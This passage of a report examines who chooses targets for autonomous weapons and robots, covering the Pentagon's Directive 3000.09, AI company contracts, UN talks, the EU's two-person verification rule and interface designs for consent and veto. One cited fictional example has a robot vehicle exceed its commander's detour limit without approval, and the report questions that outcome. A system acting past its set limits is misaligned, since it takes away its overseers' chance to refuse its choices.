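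The crew also got little help from their equipment. Altitude appeared as a number on a small separate screen, so operators had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the plane was rising or falling. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, describe another possible cause. The ship's track number for the airliner changed during the encounter and the old one went to a distant military aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about the wrong plane. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines both Vincennes and Patriot, traces such accidents partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

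If the crews had always trusted the machine, the airliner might have survived but the Tornado would still have been lost, and the reverse might have happened if they had always trusted their own judgment. We can't tell from either incident whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because nobody has a comparable count of the times each was right. In both incidents, the crew had very little time and no independent way to check what they believed. A better check would have helped whether the crew or the machine made the final decision.

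### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person is present but doesn't really decide anything, and it asked for human control over individual attacks. The phrase caught on without an agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most definitions share, which a lobby robot could also meet or fail:

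- The operator has enough training and clear enough information. The guard knows who is expected and what the outline on the screen means.
- The operator can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. The guard can stop the robot before it reaches the wrong person.
- The system is predictable and reliable, and its developers have tested it well.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

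Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, if people think a robot shouldn't follow a visitor into the toilet, it must stop at the door. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

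Having a person in the loop is different from meeting these conditions. A guard who presses "yes" without understanding the software can fail the tracing condition. A robot that chooses human targets by itself could in principle meet both conditions, if it responded to the right reasons and somebody who understood it took responsibility for it. The account therefore deals well with the objections about error and responsibility, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Asaro, who thinks that a person must make the decision to kill.

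### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control, at least in armies, with "meaningful human command". They think it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then hold them back so that people can supervise them. Supervision also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made the machines attractive. They take the term from Devitt (2023) but base it on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. A commander would state the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and the machine would work out how to achieve it.

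They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital:

1. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate risk.
2. The commander tells it to stay hidden, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.
3. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through.
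4. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for a detour it is, because waiting in silence could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle went past a limit when nobody could stop it, and the approval came afterwards. If the limit had been "ask me before you follow anyone else", a late approval would be worth much less to the stranger whom the robot had already followed, and might be worth nothing if the robot were armed.

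The vehicle in the story also never selects a person, which would be the hardest case. The commander decided who needed evacuation and where to take them, and delegated only the route. This is compatible with designation, but an order such as "stop anyone who enters the yard" is not, because the machine must decide whom it covers. Hepworth and colleagues would handle accountability through the rules and discipline of the whole unit instead of one person's power to intervene. That may identify somebody to blame later, but nobody would have had the chance to refuse the machine's choice.

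### What the public thinks

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite pictures to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The survey ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

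The automatic defence system had the least support in every country, but only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. People were more willing to accept AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes, which is nomination in the sense used here.

The researchers found that support across all six uses was most strongly linked to the belief that AI benefits society, with each additional point of belief going with 0.45 points more support. Favourable attitudes to military force came next, at 0.17. The conviction that machines must never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support (−0.01). It was linked to lower support for the automatic defence system, but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits was linked to support. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of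 military AI, perhaps because they assumed that other countries would build it anyway.

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that support falls most sharply when a system combines lethal force with a lack of human oversight. The wording of the questions may account for some of this. Only the question about the lethal system stated that no human would intervene. The matching non-lethal question described AI that controls drones to disrupt enemy communications, without mentioning whether anyone could step in. The lethal system was also described as defensive, so a machine that hunts for people might have received less support. None of the respondents were living through the war in Ukraine, and the survey had no questions about robots that watch or follow civilians.

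### Where AI developers drew the line in 2026

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). A public quarrel followed over what the military could do with the companies' models.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, objected mainly to the risk of error, writing that current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself and lacks the judgment of trained troops. He supported partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical for national defence. Someone who believes that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity would still object if the software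 became more reliable.

The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that the restrictions built into Anthropic's model, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought a supplier's open and honest restrictions were not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. A separate August ruling in Anthropic's favour remained in force. Anthropic petitioned the appeals court in October, and Morse expects the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

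Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the principles of the February agreement. This is weaker than requiring a human to choose each target, since a commander can take responsibility for a weapon that picks its own. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states a firmer limit, that the company's technology may not be used to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract itself forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on its models running only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need software on board. A model in the cloud could still nominate targets for a person to approve.

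Google's contract states that the system should not be used for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted by The Next Web. The same contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as reported in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An officer who spends a minute on each target would presumably count as "appropriate" oversight, but the reported wording doesn't exclude one who spends a second.

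## Who may choose the target under existing rules?

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon rules out directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main department policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US military adopted in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It classifies weapons by whether a person selected their targets, but it doesn't require a person to select them. It doesn't cover unarmed robots, which fall under other rules, such as the EU's AI Act and the policies of individual police forces.

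### Weapons whose targets a person has selected

The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".
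- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The operator must be a person. If the guard's robot were a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous on rungs 1 to 3 of the ladder, operator-supervised on rung 4, and autonomous without supervision on rung 5.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to select. The definition therefore allows nomination. It sets no minimum for how long operators must look or what they must know, so even a one-second approval seems to count. A separate rule in the directive requires the interface to make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs. In the lobby,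 the guard would have to know whether a tap sends the robot off or only draws an outline.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers meant it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If it loses the selected vehicle and strikes a similar one beside it, it is still semi-autonomous, even though nobody selected the second vehicle. The military has to reduce such "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels, though not to the lowest possible level. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "semi-autonomous" how reliably a weapon attacks only the targets its operator selects.

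Missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses them in a way that maximizes the chance that only selected targets will be in the missile's view. A guard who knows that a visitor is alone in a meeting room does something similar by telling a robot to go there and follow whoever it finds. If a colleague has joined the visitor by the time the robot arrives, the instruction no longer picks out one person.

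### When the operator selects a group

An operator can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The 2023 text defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called this the most significant clarification in the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The 2012 version used the term without defining it, which caused considerable confusion.

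A guard in the lobby who says "those four people at the desk" has selected a group. "Anyone in a blue jacket" describes only a type of person, so a weapon given that instruction would be autonomous.

The definition still doesn't settle what happens when a targeted group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

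A tank moving at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 550 square kilometres. Other tanks of the same model may be in that area too, and the drones probably can't tell them apart. The commander selected a particular group, but in practice the drones would be attacking a type of target. A time limit on the selection would help, as would a rule that it lapses once the group disperses. The 2023 text has neither, though it requires weapons to finish their attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions.

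### What the Pentagon has to approve

The directive doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Three officials decide each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review.

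Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

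The last three exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. But as Scharre explains, equipment includes aircraft and vehicles, which may have people in them. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 would have counted as a materiel target, despite its crew of two. The exemption for defending bases resembles the one Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow, but theirs covers incoming rockets, which carry nobody.

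A weapon that could select its own targets needs review even if its crew never uses that ability, unless one of the other exemptions applies. This matters because many weapons can do more than their users allow. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, but a change of policy could remove that operator without any change to the drone.

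All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. That's reasonable, since a crew under rocket fire needs different rules from a crew watching a road. But as Human Rights Watch (2023) objects, the directive doesn't specify who determines the right level. Judgment over the use of force is also broader than judgment about each target. A commander who decides to send a weapon into an area for an hour has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the weapon then picks every target.

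The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons to include those that need no operator input after activation, and it sets out how the military can get approval for them. Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

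People outside the government can't easily tell how demanding the reviews are. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, according to Human Rights Watch. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any specific weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Their silence could mean that the military has had nothing to review, or that it has approved weapons the public doesn't know about.

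The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A legislative provision summarized by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and explain why the waiver was necessary and how long it would last.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

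The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had much the same structure. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and turned a vague review process into a usable procedure, but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Several wording changes, however, affect who chooses the target.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
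| People as targets | The exemption for defensive weapons excludes "selecting humans as targets" | The exemption covers only "materiel targets" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

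Under the 2012 rule, a drone that lost its radio link could still attack a target that an authorised person had already selected, but it couldn't pick another. The 2023 text has only a general requirement that a weapon which can't stay within its commander's limits must end the attack or get more input from an operator.

The missing sentence probably makes less practical difference than it appears to. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would normally need senior approval because it would have an autonomous mode. The 2012 text also let officials approve weapons outside its standard categories. But it required designers to prevent a drone that lost contact from selecting new targets, whether by design or through a fault. If a fault causes a drone to select new targets now, only the general rules on testing and reliability apply. The specific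 rule seems worth having because jamming is common in war.

Scharre considers the old and new wording equivalent on people as targets. Neither version prohibits a weapon that selects people. Both exclude such weapons from the exemption for defensive systems, so the military needs senior approval or a waiver to develop one. Human Rights Watch regards the lack of a prohibition as a central failing and wants an outright ban. It also notes that the revision removed several uses of the word "control", which US diplomats had repeatedly opposed at the UN. A Pentagon official explained that the word had led to questions about how control differs from judgment.

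In 2012, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception, but the directive still requires the review in a part that the waiver doesn't cover.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and a new version could change any of the rules described above.

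The memorandum outlines the new text only in general terms. AI systems must respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable for legal obligations such as privacy and civil liberties. Systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as allowing people to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum doesn't require a person to select the target first, so a lobby robot that picked strangers to follow would meet this definition if a guard could watch it and press a stop button.

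Outside experts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that people still apply the term "autonomous weapon" mainly to drones and munitions. Increasingly, higher-level software combines information from many sensors, assigns targets and sends out the drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover that software too.

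Suppose a dispatch program in the lobby decides which visitor each of five robots should follow. Each robot follows only the person the program assigns to it, so none of the robots chooses a target. An inspector who examined them one at a time could conclude that none was autonomous, even though the guard didn't choose any of the targets.

Under the 2023 text, an operator is a person, so a target picked by software alone was not "selected by an operator", and a drone that attacks it isn't semi-autonomous. The text doesn't make clear whether the military must review the dispatch software itself. CSIS is a little unclear on this too. Its proposed definition covers software that both selects and engages targets, but it also says that anything whose actions can lead to a kill should fall within the directive. A program that only nominates targets for a person to approve would meet only the second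 test. That broader test would bring many more systems under the directive, but CSIS doesn't want to slow autonomy down. It urges the military to start experimenting now, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine.

Just Security proposes keeping the existing categories but clarifying them. It says the Pentagon should state how narrowly an operator must define a target group and explain where AI agents that plan and propose operations fit. This seems the more useful change for keeping the choice with a person. If "target group" can mean every tank in a district, a weapon can pick its own targets and still count as semi-autonomous, no matter how much software the definition covers.

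Congress may add its own rules. In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved measures on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon can also waive the directive's main review.

### The talks at the United Nations

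Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target date for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument; Human Rights Watch had counted more than 70 in early 2023. But on 21 November 2026, the treaty's members extended the talks to 2028 without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

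The negotiators' draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term most other states and campaigners prefer. Like "appropriate levels" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" lets the amount of human involvement vary with the situation. This wording probably makes agreement easier but weakens the rule, because governments that disagree about whether a person must choose each target could all accept it.

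The main parties want quite different things:

- The United States has opposed negotiating new international law and argued for voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.
- Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has also opposed a treaty.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable, and all those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require human supervision.
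- Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would need meaningful human control.

The Red Cross and the campaigners would both require a person to choose the target when it is a human being, which is where the objections about error and dignity are most serious. Under either proposal, a supervised system could still select incoming rockets by itself.

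Governments also disagree about which existing weapons a treaty would cover. A 2021 UN report said the Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have been used autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer says a human operator fully controls its strikes. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence considers Russia's V2U drone autonomous. These disputes are hard to settle because the same drone can attack with or without an operator's approval, and the wreckage may not show which happened. A rule about who chose the target therefore needs records of the choice as well as a definition.

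The United States and China made a narrower statement in November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Being involved also requires less than choosing the target, since a commander who only sets a confidence threshold, as in the dispute over Israel's Lavender system, could count as involved.

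### Two people for a face match in the EU

The US directive covers armed systems in the Defense Department and excludes unarmed ones. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One of the Act's rules specifies how many people must agree before anyone acts on a machine's proposal.

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. In the lobby, the rule would work like this:

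1. The robot's camera scans everyone who comes in, and the software matches one face with a list of banned visitors.
2. A guard compares the camera picture with the one on the list and confirms the match.
3. A second qualified person makes the same comparison separately.
4. Only if both confirm the match may the robot follow the visitor or a guard stop them.

This rule is much more demanding than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "separately" rules out a supervisor initialing the first guard's answer without looking. Evidence is needed to show whether a second reviewer catches many more mistakes, but the rule is specific enough for an inspector to check whether it was followed.

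The rule doesn't cover every robot that recognises or selects people. Software that compares a visitor's face with the photograph on their pass only confirms a claimed identity, which the act treats separately. A robot that follows a person the guard has tapped on a screen, and recognises them by their grey coat, probably isn't covered either, because it doesn't establish who they are. Nor is a robot that selects strangers by their posture, unless it also tries to identify them. The rule protects people from mistaken identity, but not necessarily from being followed for no good reason.

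EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for two people in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these fields, since it can lead to arrest or deportation. The act separately prohibits police, in general, from identifying people live in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

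The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the act's other requirements for high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that has one guard approve every match doesn't break Article 14(5), though data-protection law already restricts its use of facial recognition.

### When police follow someone

Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control. States, courts and individual police departments set most of the rules for drones used only for surveillance.

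Many US departments base their drone policies on a template from Lexipol, a company that writes manuals for police. The template prohibits random surveillance, harassment, and targeting a person solely because of characteristics such as race or religion. These rules limit an officer's reasons for watching somebody, but they don't specify whether the officer has to choose that person or may leave the choice to software. A program that followed anyone who ran from a patrol car might comply, because running isn't a protected characteristic and the surveillance isn't random.

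In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots with deadly force in extreme cases, but only if one of a few high-ranking officers authorised it. The supervisors reversed the decision a week later after public protests, although the policy concerned robots under an officer's remote control and would have kept the choice of target with people.

Courts have paid more attention to how much the police can learn about a person's movements. Baltimore's police used aircraft to photograph about 90% of the city during daylight, with each person visible only as a dot, then traced people backwards and forwards from crime scenes. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that looking up those movements was a search under the US Constitution and so required a warrant. The police had recorded everyone first and chosen their targets later, and the court ruled against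 the programme even though human analysts made that choice.

A British case came closer to the question of who selects the target. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which the judges called the "who question". Officers compiled the list and decided whether to stop anyone the software flagged, so the judges objected to the lack of clear limits on the officers' choices, not to software making the choice. The same problem would arise if a guard could choose a robot's target by tapping a screen, without clear limits on whom to select.

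## Which interface designs keep the person's choice in force?

Rules can limit whom a guard may follow, as the judges wanted in the Bridges case. An interface only needs to ensure that the robot follows the person the guard chose, from the first tap until the release. The design decisions below are listed in roughly the order the guard would meet them. Experiments support some of them, while others are only proposals.

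### Before the robot moves

If the guard already knows who needs an escort, the screen can start with plain video and record the guard's tap before the software shows a suggestion. The guard can then compare the suggestion with their own choice. But this is weak protection, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments also answered first and still often switched to the robot's answer.

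Having the guard tap a target before the software suggests one may be more useful for the record it creates than for the protection it gives the guard's choice. If the log keeps the guard's first tap, the software's suggestion and the final choice, a manager can count how often the guard switches to the software's suggestion and check some of those cases afterwards. Tapping first adds a few seconds per target, and it can't work when the software has to find somebody the guard hasn't noticed, such as a banned visitor in a crowd.

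Software that shows candidates can outline all six people in the lobby in the same way or preselect one. Preselection saves effort, but the operator then approves the software's choice instead of making their own. That is a good reason to preselect nobody, although the most relevant experiment partly contradicts this rule.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, analysed results from 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones scouting roads for a convoy. The drones photographed people on the ground, and the participant or the software classified each person as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each participant completed four five-minute missions, each under a different arrangement.

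| Arrangement | What the software did | Correct targets | Workload score | Chose an unsafe road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found people but suggested nothing | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Suggested a category, which the participant then had to select | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Preselected a category, which the participant confirmed or changed | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
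| Veto | Recorded a category, which the participant could change afterwards | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Advice and consent differed only in whether the software had already filled in its answer. Participants got significantly more targets right, and reported less work and stress, when the answer was filled in. The software correctly labelled about 92% of the people it found, so participants who accepted its answer were usually right.

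It's less clear whether preselection also made participants miss more of the software's mistakes. According to the paper's results, more wrong labels went uncorrected as automation increased, but according to its discussion, participants made the most corrections under consent.

The case for the rule is stronger in the lobby than in this experiment. A filled-in answer saved participants from choosing a category in a menu, but selecting one of six outlined people takes a single tap whether or not the software highlights one of them. For a robot that follows strangers, identical outlines therefore seem the better default, with a "none of these" button and a way to mark somebody the software has missed. A drone that films its owner can safely preselect the owner.

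After the guard taps, the robot should show the guard whom it is about to follow, and where. The picture has to come from the robot's current view, because a delay or an automatic correction may have moved the selection box from the visitor to the courier. The picture the guard tapped can stay beside it for comparison.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI programs that act on a bank's behalf. The person approving an action would see the specific item it affects. The paper is a working draft and reports no test of the idea. Showing the target back to the guard will probably catch some slips but not all, as with the green highlight in Kavousian and colleagues' pointing experiment. It also requires a second tap, which guards may learn to make without looking.

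### Waiting for a yes or counting down to a no

Under management by consent, the robot acts only if the guard approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the guard objects, for example during a ten-second countdown.

Suppose the guard has other work and looks at this screen every 30 seconds. If the robot must wait for the guard's consent, a proposal that appears at a random moment waits 15 seconds on average to be seen. If the robot instead acts when a ten-second countdown ends, the guard sees only one proposal in three before time runs out, with five seconds left on average. The robot acts on the other two before the guard has seen them.

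*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested a time-limited veto in a simulation where one operator managed four armed drones. Of the four levels of decision support compared, the veto gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake.

Rebensky and colleagues found nearly the same overall accuracy with consent and veto, but under veto participants corrected the fewest of the software's mistakes and found fewer of the people the drones had missed. The researchers excluded six participants with extreme trust or distrust scores, who may have been the most likely to check everything or nothing.

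Neither experiment compares approval directly with a countdown. Rebensky and colleagues' "veto" had no countdown, because the software acted first and informed the participant afterwards (level 7 on the ten-level scale). Mitchell and colleagues tested a countdown (level 6), but the next level down in their experiment was level 4, where the software made a suggestion and operators had to carry it out themselves. In both experiments, though, management by exception did well on average but let through more of the mistakes a human is there to catch.

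Under management by exception, a supervisor must also decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. A supervisor who intervenes early may have little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for evidence may leave little time to act. If the robot waits for a "yes", the guard largely avoids this problem when choosing a target, but still faces it once the robot is moving.

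Management by exception may also free less of the operator's attention than buyers expect. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimates how many drones one person can supervise. Drones lose time when their operator loses track of the situation. Even under management by exception, accounting for this lowered the estimate by 36%, which would reduce an estimate of ten drones to about six.

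A countdown is still reasonable when waiting is dangerous or a mistake would do little harm. But the "no" has to work whenever the guard presses it. If the link has a half-second delay, a "no" pressed after 9.8 seconds reaches the robot at 10.3, after it has set off. The robot should treat that late "no" as an order to stop. Liu and Xu (2025) state this as a general principle in *Human-controllable AI*, but don't test it. In their example, when a doctor disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the doctor's revision must take effect.

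For a robot that follows strangers, requiring the guard's consent seems clearly better. The visitor loses only 15 seconds, and a guard who is looking elsewhere can't approve anyone by accident.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only if they catch mistakes the first one misses. In the earlier example, face-matching software flags 9 wanted people and 100 others. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones, and police act only if both approve.

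| Reviewers | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.1 | 30 | 21% |
| Two whose mistakes are independent | 7.3 | 9 | 45% |
| Two who tend to fall for the same alerts | 7.3 | 15 | 32% |
| Two, but the second always agrees with the first | 8.1 | 30 | 21% |

The third row assumes that half the false alerts look convincing and the other half are obviously false. Each reviewer approves 55% of the convincing ones and 5% of the obvious ones, which is still 30% overall. But about 15% of the false alerts get approval from both reviewers, instead of 9%, because the same faces mislead them both.

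If both reviewers see the same box and the same high score, their mistakes are likely to overlap even more. The EU's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" rules out the fourth row but not the third.

It might be better to show the second reviewer the visitor's photograph next to six unmarked people and ask which one is the visitor, rather than ask "Is this the visitor?" A reviewer can agree with the first reviewer every time on a yes-or-no question without looking, but would agree only one time in six by guessing among six people. This is a proposal, since none of the experiments in this section tested pairs of reviewers.

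The second reviewer takes up staff time and loses some true matches (7.3 remain instead of 8.1). A second review is worthwhile before a robot follows someone suspected of being a banned visitor, but excessive before it escorts someone to a meeting room.

### Keeping the lock in view

Once the robot is moving, the guard needs to see whether it is still tracking the right person. A confidence score isn't enough, because the score stayed high throughout for the tracker that switched dancers. The screen could show the picture the guard tapped beside a live close-up, with the time since the last clear view and a plain status such as "following", "estimating" or "lost". This takes little space, but someone still needs to test whether guards using it would notice a switch.

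An interface for several robots should show each robot's status the same way in every view. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display in which an operator supervises drones on a miniature model of a city. Every view uses the same markings to show whether a drone is flying itself or under manual control. In an early version, selecting a drone made the model centre on and follow it. Pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers changed this to a gentler zoom.

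Six experienced pilots tried the system in simulated building inspections, and Xu and colleagues paused the simulations to ask them questions. The pilots' average score on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The pilots liked the display, but the researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary screen, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

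More information can also make results worse. Mitchell and colleagues got their worst results with a level of support that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators saw the predictions, tried to improve the whole schedule for all four drones, and became overwhelmed.

Alerts let the guard look away some of the time. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, designed graduated alerts for people who film herds and don't want to scare them. Software calculates the share of animals with their heads up, a sign of watchfulness, and compares it with a threshold the operator sets with a slider:

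- Below half the threshold, the indicator is green.
- From half the threshold upwards, it is yellow, with no sound.
- Above the threshold, it turns red and chimes once. If this lasts more than ten seconds, a prompt flashes.

With five zebras and a threshold of 0.3, one raised head (a proportion of 0.2) gives yellow and two (0.4) give red. At a threshold of 0.5, which suits animals used to people, two raised heads give only yellow. A red alert requires three video frames in a row above the threshold, so a single misread frame doesn't set it off. The display also shows the operator when the software has low confidence about any of the animals, and a guard would need the same notice about people.

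Kline and colleagues replayed seven recorded missions. Herds fled in four of them, and the software would have given its first alert 22 to 91 seconds before they fled (51 on average). The researchers then simulated an operator who always intervened within five seconds of an alert. Disturbed behaviour fell from 14 seconds per mission under manual piloting to 1 second, and the share of usable video rose from 71.9% to 82.8%.

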